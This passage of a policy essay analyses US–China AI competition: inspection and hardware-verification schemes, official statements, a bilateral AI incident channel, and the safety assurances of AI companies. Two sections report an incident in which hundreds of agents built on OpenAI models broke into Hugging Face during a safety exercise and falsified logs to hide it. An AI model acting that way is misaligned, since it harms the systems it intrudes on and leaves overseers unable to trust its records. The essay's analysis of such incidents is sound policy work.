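States that are ahead therefore have reason to prefer the sovereignty guarantee, and states that are behind have reason to refuse it. Aarne and Petrie think a state that is behind may press for a balance of power guarantee early, while its army still gives it leverage, because it might be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. Even if a state building up its AI sincerely offers a sovereignty guarantee, its rival could see the offer as a disguised demand for surrender.

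### Openness and secrecy

A rival that studies a developer's training methods closely enough to confirm that they are harmless also learns how to copy them, and may learn how to attack the data centre. Mueller argues more generally that openness can calm a rival's suspicions while making the rival more capable. The leading developer has the most to lose by opening up, and its assurances are the ones the rival most needs to check.

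In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Openness about results gives away less than openness about methods, since a company can publish a model's test scores without publishing how it trained the model. But scores may frighten a rival by showing how powerful the system is, and they reveal very little about what its owner wants to do with it.

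Baker and colleagues propose letting inspectors test a model without seeing it. The two sides would jointly guard a small group of computers. The owner would load its model, the inspectors would load their tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. The inspectors would want to hide their questions so that the owner couldn't prepare for them, and the owner would want proof that the questions weren't designed to extract secrets. The software could ease both worries by running the tests on the model while blocking access to its weights. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, one of whom helped design flexHEGs, concede that such proofs still take too much computing power for most AI work.

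These methods challenge Vaynman and Volpe's claim that inspection must give away too much. If the equipment worked, inspectors could look inside while learning less about everything else, though AI would be no easier to recognise from outside. But each side would have to trust the equipment. Cryptographers have long suspected the American National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in public encryption standards, and a Chinese engineer would look for similar weaknesses in an American guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor and that a chip would run only when both agreed, which might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent. Publishing the design would help both sides search it for hidden weaknesses, but would also help a cheat find ways around it.

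### Why a rival that sees small stakes may refuse inspection

Inspection is less useful to a rival that has little to fear. In the worked example of the rival's inference, a rival that believed the builder's fears put the chance that the builder was greedy at 0.43. Suppose a perfect inspection could settle the question. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival would attack without an inspection and lose c. With one, it would attack only a greedy builder, so its expected loss would fall to 0.43c, a saving of 0.57c. If exploitation would be only 1.25 times as bad as war, the rival would wait without an inspection, and having one would save it only 0.11c. If exploitation would be less bad than war, inspection would save it nothing, because it wouldn't attack even a builder it knew to be greedy. The rival might still use what it learned to plan its own arms, but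 that too matters less if the technology seems unlikely to work.

The rival's burden doesn't shrink in the same way. Inspection agreements are usually mutual, so the rival would have to let foreigners into its own data centres, pay for the devices and risk exposing its companies' secrets. A government that thinks the whole subject is hype may also suspect the inspections are an excuse for spying.

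Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two blocs gives a similar answer. Each side compares the present balance of power with a race that it might win but that might also end in a disaster for everyone, such as losing control of AI. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and breaking the agreement first gives a 75 per cent chance of winning, they find that a perceived 10 per cent chance of disaster could be enough to hold both sides to the agreement. In a simpler version that values defeat and disaster at zero, racing and keeping the agreement are worth the same when the chance of disaster is 11 per cent. A rival that sees only a 2 per cent chance would expect racing to be worth 1.10 times as much as the present balance, so it would race. Wanting the prize and discounting the danger would be enough to make it race, even if it didn't believe in a decisive strategic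 advantage.

A rival that doubts both the prize and the danger of AI has less reason to cheat, which suits Vaynman and Volpe's conditions, but it also has little reason to sign. The builder could offer to open its own facilities and pay the whole cost, but it would still expose its secrets, and its legislature might object to an agreement that required nothing of the other side. Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEGs until they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A rival convinced only by a sudden advance would have to wait years for the hardware, and in the meantime would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

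## What Washington and Beijing say about AI, and how each reads the other

Neither the United States nor China can yet inspect the other's AI programme closely, so each judges the other mostly by speeches, policy papers and visible actions such as export rules. American officials describe a large prize and offer a rival little reassurance, while Chinese officials offer a good deal of it and seldom mention a prize.

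### What Washington says

The main American text is *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". In an opening statement, Donald Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively so that the United States can keep its "global military preeminence", and includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

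This estimate of what winning would bring is high, but like Amodei's "robust military superiority", it falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. In September 2026 Trump went further with the slogan that whoever wins AI wins, though he did not say what the winner would get.

The plan contains much less about what Washington would do with its lead. Officials give defensive reasons more often in their remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen the day before, Trump said that American AI was spreading prosperity "for people all around the globe", as quoted in The Daily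 Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Like Churchill in Glasgow, Bessent explained why his side must stay ahead. Neither he nor Trump promised to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone if the lead became very large.

Trump has also rejected outside limits that might make such a promise easier to believe. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said in Shenzhen, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. SI stands for "super intelligence", and the administration has used that name for all artificial intelligence since an executive order in September. A Chinese official who reads about the "SI era" in an American document may therefore take it as a forecast of machines that surpass humans when the author meant ordinary software.

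### What Beijing says

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan, at a conference in Shanghai. It calls AI a potential "international public good" and asks for cooperation on standards, open-source software and help for poorer countries. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping made much the same case at the 2026 conference. The Daily Jagran quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

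A month after the 2025 conference, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through China's science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The targets are for the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. China could probably meet these targets with models somewhat behind the American ones, which suggests that the government cares about how many people use AI as well as who has the best system.

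Chinese officials also describe AI as something that nobody should fence off. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports the reply of Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, who called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". (Tseng writes for The Epoch Times, which is hostile to the Chinese government, but he quotes her directly.)

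| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Dominance, technical standards, economic and military benefits | Growth through wide use, fair access, safety |
| What the speaker intends | Keep the lead and avoid global regulation | Share the technology and keep it under human control |
| What it wants from the rival | Warnings about accidents, human control of military decisions | Fewer restrictions on chips, no exclusive groups |

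The statements in the Chinese column sound friendlier, but a country that is behind would make them whatever its motives. A security seeker would want the leader to share because it feared being left exposed, and a greedy state would want the same in order to catch up. These statements, like any follower's call for equality, are therefore poor evidence of motive.

Beyond China's public statements, its companies have published the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone run them. This is weak evidence about what China would do if it were ahead. A state that hoped to win a decisive advantage in secret would not want its best labs to publish their weights, but publishing is also a good way for a company that is behind to attract users, and Beijing could stop it as soon as a Chinese lab took the lead.

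### Do Chinese leaders see smaller stakes?

Several things suggest that Washington and Beijing see different stakes in AI. The recommendations for China's next five-year plan, which the Communist Party adopted in October 2025, talk of seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. CNAS judges that AGI does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That would be an odd thing to say if his government believed that whoever finished first in AI would rule everyone else.

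Chip purchases are more interesting because they involve money. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced that Washington lets them buy, because China was building its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI to settle everything within two or three years would presumably buy every good chip it could get. One that expected a contest lasting decades could protect its own chipmakers, even if they were many years behind, as Bessent thinks they are. In the formula for stakes, the low orders would be evidence that Beijing discounts more heavily for delay (a smaller d). They wouldn't show that it expects little from AI in the end.

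Even that conclusion is shaky, because leaders who saw enormous stakes might refuse the chips to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Bessent also had a reason to play down the sales, since critics at home wanted to know why the administration allowed them.

The chip sales raise a similar doubt about Washington. If Trump believes that whoever wins AI wins everything, it is strange that he would license any advanced chips for sale to his main competitor. The slogan may overstate what he believes, or officials may think the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The remaining restrictions cost American companies business, which is some evidence that the government sincerely values its lead, but they do not show what it wants the lead for.

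Other evidence suggests that China sees high stakes in AI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese word for "major" can also mean "primary", and the more alarming translation spreads more widely. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. An April 2023 Politburo meeting called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, so the phrase could be read as endorsing Silicon Valley's goal or as referring to systems such as chatbots.

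Some founders of Chinese labs are much clearer about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's destination was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. These statements resemble those from American labs and deserve the same suspicion, because executives in both countries want to recruit engineers and impress investors. But Liang was in the audience when Xi met private entrepreneurs in February 2025, so such ideas may reach the leadership.

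Chinese military writers have discussed decisive effects for longer. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes officers and theorists who expected that human minds would eventually be unable to keep up with machine combat. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But an army can want an advantage in speed without expecting to disarm the United States, and theorists in military academies don't set national policy.

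The evidence is thinnest for security officials. In a September 2025 safety framework, Chinese regulators addressed the possibility that people might lose control of AI, but this concerns the technology's dangers rather than what a country could gain from it. Almost nothing is publicly known about what the Ministry of State Security thinks of decisive strategic advantage.

Outsiders therefore put a lot of weight on what Chinese leaders leave out, but they may learn less from that silence than they think. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the leaders privately expect a decisive advantage from AI. Suppose also that leaders who do not expect one would stay silent about it 95 per cent of the time, and that leaders who do would stay silent 70 per cent of the time, since talking about it would invite tighter chip controls. Silence should then raise the analyst's probability that the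 leaders do not expect a decisive advantage from 50 per cent to only 58. If leaders who expected one would stay silent only 30 per cent of the time, that probability would rise to 76 per cent.

The case that Chinese leaders emphasise different stakes is quite good, and the case that they expect a slower contest is fair. The claim that they see smaller stakes overall is weaker, and could quickly become outdated if Chinese labs persuaded the party otherwise or if American systems visibly began to improve themselves.

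### How each side reads the other

Few studies examine how officials in either capital interpret the other's statements about AI. Xiao's research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo comes closest, but it covers their reaction to a machine rather than to American statements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence go beyond the evidence. This is a scholar's criticism of how Americans read China, so it isn't evidence of what the CIA believes.

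Trump's remarks are a more direct but confusing source. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports this alongside Xi's speech at the White House, where he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump may have been attributing his own view to Xi, which Jervis described as a common way to misread a rival.

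After the talks, Trump told reporters that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, which reports the remark in Arabic, leaves it unclear whether he meant Beijing or his critics. If he meant Beijing, he took a Chinese call for caution as a trick to slow the United States. A country that was behind could call for caution in order to catch up, but it could also do so because it feared the technology.

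American officials can also frighten a rival without naming it. The supply chain declaration that Mao Ning criticised does not mention China, but Tseng reports that it defines sensitive technologies partly as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. When China objects, it seems to identify itself as a hostile actor. Acheson's remarks on the NATO treaty put the Soviet Union in the same position.

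Analysts in China's state press judge American statements by American actions. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, said after the November summit that Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the harm of its latest chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), though an analyst quoted in a state newspaper was unlikely to say anything else. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was blunter, telling Bloomberg that the summit would not change America's choice to compete and that Chinese people should not have "excessive illusions" about it (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

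Some observers think Beijing now distinguishes between Trump and his government. In the same Bloomberg report, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that Chinese officials blame divisions in the administration for the latest chip curbs, and so have a reason to court the president. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments helped draft the curbs, sat beside Trump when he called Xi his friend. A Chinese diplomat who sees such divisions could believe Trump's friendly words and still expect little from the rest of his government. William Yang of the International Crisis Group adds that Beijing fears a harder line on chips once the new Congress takes office in January 2027, which is a form of the familiar worry about successors.

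Chinese state media also distinguish American companies from the American government. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a story first written for the Global Times, notes that Washington had just ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, while Microsoft already offered a DeepSeek model to its customers. The military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo did not make this distinction. The difference may only reflect their purposes, since the newspapers were courting foreign business and the officers were studying a rival.

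### One summit and two accounts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September 2026. That night the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese side published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The passages otherwise nearly match, and both include an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a second meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same three points.

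The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesman instead said that China attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice of wording. Beijing continued to say "AI". It gave up nothing by being courteous, and the courtesy is not evidence of its intentions. But if the two governments describe an agreement about one word so differently, they may find it hard to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

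The dialogue is about how the two sides will talk about AI. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first session took place under the trade mechanism, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent led it with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier. Trade officials already knew each other and could start quickly. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks too, and the two sides have to renew the trade truce by 10 January 2027.

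Either side can also leave the dialogue without losing anything, so attending does little to distinguish a security seeker from a greedy state. A greedy state would probably welcome the chance to learn what worries its rival.

Trump's other statements in those weeks did not help. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* notes that he had recently asked American companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China. According to Al Bayan, he also told reporters after the talks that the United States would keep its lead. These statements don't contradict the agreement, which doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. But the only American assurance to come out of the summit concerned accidents, and a rival that fears losing the race worries mostly about what the winner would do deliberately.

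### What an incident channel could tell a rival

The channel may still be the most useful result, because it addresses a problem both governments have an interest in solving. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by accident looks a lot like an attack. VOA mentions a case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in.

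Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has said which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would include most break-ins, which Chan's would leave out, along with a good deal of activity that both countries' intelligence services would prefer not to discuss.

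Triolo also says that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its own companies report. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an American AI agent carries out a damaging intrusion in China, and Beijing at first sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington did order it, it would send a notice calling it an accident, say, 20 per cent of the time. It would usually keep quiet, because sending one would mean admitting that the agent was American. After a real accident, Washington would send a notice only if its companies had found the problem and reported it.

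| How often Washington reports a real accident | China's belief in a deliberate attack after a notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of the time | 9% | 77% |
| 30 per cent of the time | 22% | 33% |

A notice is very reassuring when reporting at home is good, but when it is poor, neither a notice nor silence changes much. The table also shows that a channel could make the rare failure worse than having no channel, because once China believes that Washington reports nearly everything, an accident that a company has missed will look like an attack.

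A state that sends a notice gives up the ability to deny responsibility, exposes a company's failure and perhaps reveals what the company's systems can do. Using the channel is therefore a modestly credible signal, while agreeing to build one has little credibility. But a notice would be evidence only of the intentions behind a single event. A greedy state that was years away from getting what it wanted would want to avoid an accidental war as much as any other state, so it would report its accidents too.

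The channel also doesn't verify anything. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that incidents touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, but each leader would still be hearing the other side's account. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

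### What November produced

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, carries the same passage. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he said they were still setting up the incident channel. He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests differ.

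The exchange on testing is the most promising item. If the two sides only describe their methods, each will learn a little about how careful the other wants to look. Running each other's tests and comparing results would be a small step towards verifying how dangerous the models are, but not what their owners plan to do with them.

Over the next ten days, the two sides competed more than they reassured each other. Washington and its partners signed their declaration on 15 November. By the following day, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Xi broke with nearly five decades of practice by meeting him at the airport.

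The presidents met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it "always" under human control. The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's report mentioned no limits on military systems. It also recalls that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The new agreement covers a wider range of operations, but so far less of it has been put in writing.

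The rule's requirements remain unclear. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to settle which operations are "major", how much human participation is enough, or how either could monitor the other. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

Even a precise and honest version of the rule would do little to reassure a rival that feared a decisive strategic advantage. The rule guards against a war that a machine starts by mistake, but a government that wanted to use AI to disarm its rival could follow it perfectly, since a human would give the order. Greedy states and security seekers can both sign it without giving anything up, so it is cheap talk as an assurance about aims, though it may be quite valuable for safety if the armed forces follow it. Bessent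 presented it as separate from the competition, and in the same interview he said that American labs must keep their lead.

The officials' second round of talks was scheduled for after the summit. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and UDN gave the date as the 27th. So far, only the results of the presidents' meeting can be judged, and Bloomberg reported no breakthrough there.

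In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. A rival could learn more from such a rule than from another joint statement. As with Gorbachev's reforms, neither government would have to trust the other first. The rule would also be visible from abroad, because developers would have to change what they do. China already has rules on what many AI services must do before they reach the public, and its regulators say they want more. In Washington, such a rule would conflict with Trump's promise in Shenzhen not to let anything control or stifle the technology.

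## Assurances from AI companies

Companies train the most capable AI systems, and their executives explain their reasons in public more often than ministers do. They usually describe those reasons as defensive. Anthropic has published the fullest explanation, much of it in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The argument for being at the front

The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
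2. The stakes are extreme, and the result depends on who builds the technology and how.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. A careful company does more good at the front than it would by staying out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a developer who declines to build deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wants developers to slow down.

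For the fourth premise, Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, job candidates and customers reward it, and competitors copy it. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in it.

Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example makes other developers careful enough to cut the risk of disaster by a fifth. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, raising the risk by more than a quarter, the company has increased the risk overall, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Neither effect is easy to measure. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is bad because even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate and, as Amodei concedes,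 a company can set an example from second place.

Any competitor can accept the first two premises. If it also thinks it is the careful one, it has the same reason to race. The argument can therefore lead competitors to race even if they are all sincere.

### How it reads to a rival that accepts only part of it

| What the rival thinks | How the company's buildup looks |
|---|---|
| All four premises are true | A sensible precaution |
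| Powerful AI would not come soon without companies like this one | The company is creating the danger it warns about |
| The stakes are modest | A sales pitch, or a way to slow competitors down |
| The stakes are extreme, but this company is no more careful than others | A reason to build faster |
| The company is careful, but its government will decide how to use the results | A weapon in the making |

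Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

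Amodei described that advantage in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies should keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei presents this as a defence of democracy, and the offer to share is a real concession. But the plan succeeds only if China gives up the contest. A Chinese official could agree that Anthropic is the most careful developer and still dread its success, since a careful company might be more likely to make the plan work.

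Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, urges American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It says that the company hopes for peaceful relations and doesn't want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. It also says that the competition has no finish line, which is more reassuring than the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage. But it calls the lead a prerequisite for obtaining "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and expects transformative AI by 2028. In January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei had written that the "critical period" would probably fall within the next several years, while China was still short of advanced chips. An official who believed all this would conclude that China's most dangerous years were about to begin, a belief that makes a preventive attack tempting.

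Amodei's essay of September 2026 had a similar problem. Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", which China's Foreign Ministry dismissed as fearmongering. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

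A Global Times editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since the newspaper might have attacked any American proposal that mentioned chips. Amodei's requests for pacing and export controls are consistent if a Chinese lead is the worst outcome, as he assumes, because holding China back gives American companies time to be careful. But he says that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Like Churchill's naval holiday, it would let both sides spend less effort while the leader stayed ahead. Anthropic also gives up little by asking for export controls, because chipmakers would lose the sales and the controls hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the request can't do much to prove that Amodei is sincere.

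### A competitor that professes smaller stakes

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. He was claiming lower stakes than Amodei, or at least a danger that each company could handle alone.

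Meta's chief executive may believe that, but he also had a reason to say it. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their present order, which suits the leaders better than it suits Meta. Meta's delay is better evidence than its chief executive's opinion, since the company presumably gave something up by delaying, but it only shows that Meta was worried about one model.

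Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House accord on AI safety, but he had not changed his position, because the accord includes no request to slow down. Amodei would see Zuckerberg's reply as further evidence for the first premise, since it shows that a large competitor intends to carry on. A rival that plays down the stakes can therefore strengthen the builder's case for building.

### Three audiences

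Rival firms are best equipped to check a company's claims. They can test its released models and hire people who used to work there, and they know from experience which precautions are expensive. They mostly want to know whether the company will slow down if they do. A company's own government can demand documents, threaten to regulate and refuse to buy its products. It wants to know whether they are safe and whether the company will help it.

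A foreign government can test a company's public models, estimate how many chips the company has and send spies, but it can seldom find out what the company's unreleased models can do. It worries mainly about what the company's own government would do with those models, and the company may not know that either.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, shows how differently these audiences can see the same act. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners so they could repair their software. Anthropic says the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs also benefited Firefox users in China. But a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling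 gun". Anthropic quoted the remark in a paper arguing that America should move quickly to protect its lead.

Investors are listening too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and some readers took the September essay for marketing. A company that misleads investors in a final S-1 can face lawsuits, so a false warning there would be riskier than one in an essay. A foreign ministry that wants to know what Anthropic thinks of its own technology might learn more from the final S-1's section on risks than from Amodei's writing for the general public.

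### What CSET and Brundage would ask for

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied costly signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), using the same four kinds of cost as Quek. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or sink costs in testing facilities. It can take on installment costs by accepting continual verification, such as accounting for how it uses its chips. Investments in interpretable models are reducible costs, which the company pays at the start and may recover later.

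One of the paper's case studies covers the release of large language models. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the paper treats the delay as a signal that Anthropic would give up an early lead to avoid a frantic race. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had little to gain by praising a competitor. The signal worked on its intended audience, people who follow AI safety. It is much less clear that anyone in Beijing noticed, or would have seen more than an American company launching a product after its competitor did.

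A CSET paper warns that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they don't know enough about the technology. A company and its government are more believable when their messages match, but the paper says private firms may have interests at odds with those of the countries where they are based. If the messages conflict, a foreign observer has to decide whose message counts more.

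Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, asked what a company would have to prove. According to Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the American election of November 2024, outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

- the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves steal its technology
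- what it says about testing and reducing risks is complete and accurate
- what it says about how people use its systems is complete and accurate
- it isn't planning deliberate harm, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs early enough to act

The fourth is the hardest and matters most to a rival state. It also addresses the worry that intentions change, since it requires early warning instead of a permanent promise.

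Brundage acknowledges that dual uses and trade secrets would make AI hard to inspect. Volkswagen deceived regulators even about something as narrow as car emissions. He proposes closer tracking of chips, neutral auditors who vouch for claims without publishing the evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report a secret data centre or a doctored test. He would start with pilots, inspired by a joint American and Soviet experiment on detecting underground nuclear tests.

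Brundage deliberately excludes the fear that a rival country will win economically because of its AI. This keeps the problem manageable, but a company could pass his whole test and still leave its rivals afraid of falling behind.

### What the companies have promised, and what it cost them

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic tried to bind itself by making the promise public, since breaking it would embarrass a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

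The new condition follows from the defensive argument, since a careful company that stops while others carry on gives up its place at the front. But the condition removes most of the assurance. If five companies adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead, so at least four would be free to continue. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, nobody would have to stop. The penalty for breaking the old promise was also too small to keep it in place, since Anthropic could rewrite the rule by itself and face only some bad publicity.

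In the November essay, Amodei newly promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would learn this or why it would then stop. Only Anthropic can judge whether the condition has been met, so for now the promise is cheap talk.

OpenAI's pauses had sunk costs in lost training time and sales. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped a release planned for October.

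Assurances from AI companies reveal less about motives than their size suggests. A reckless company would also want to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits, and OpenAI paused after its own failures. A company that shelves a release still has the model, and a foreign government that fears a secret American lead could find an unreleased model more worrying than one it can buy and test.

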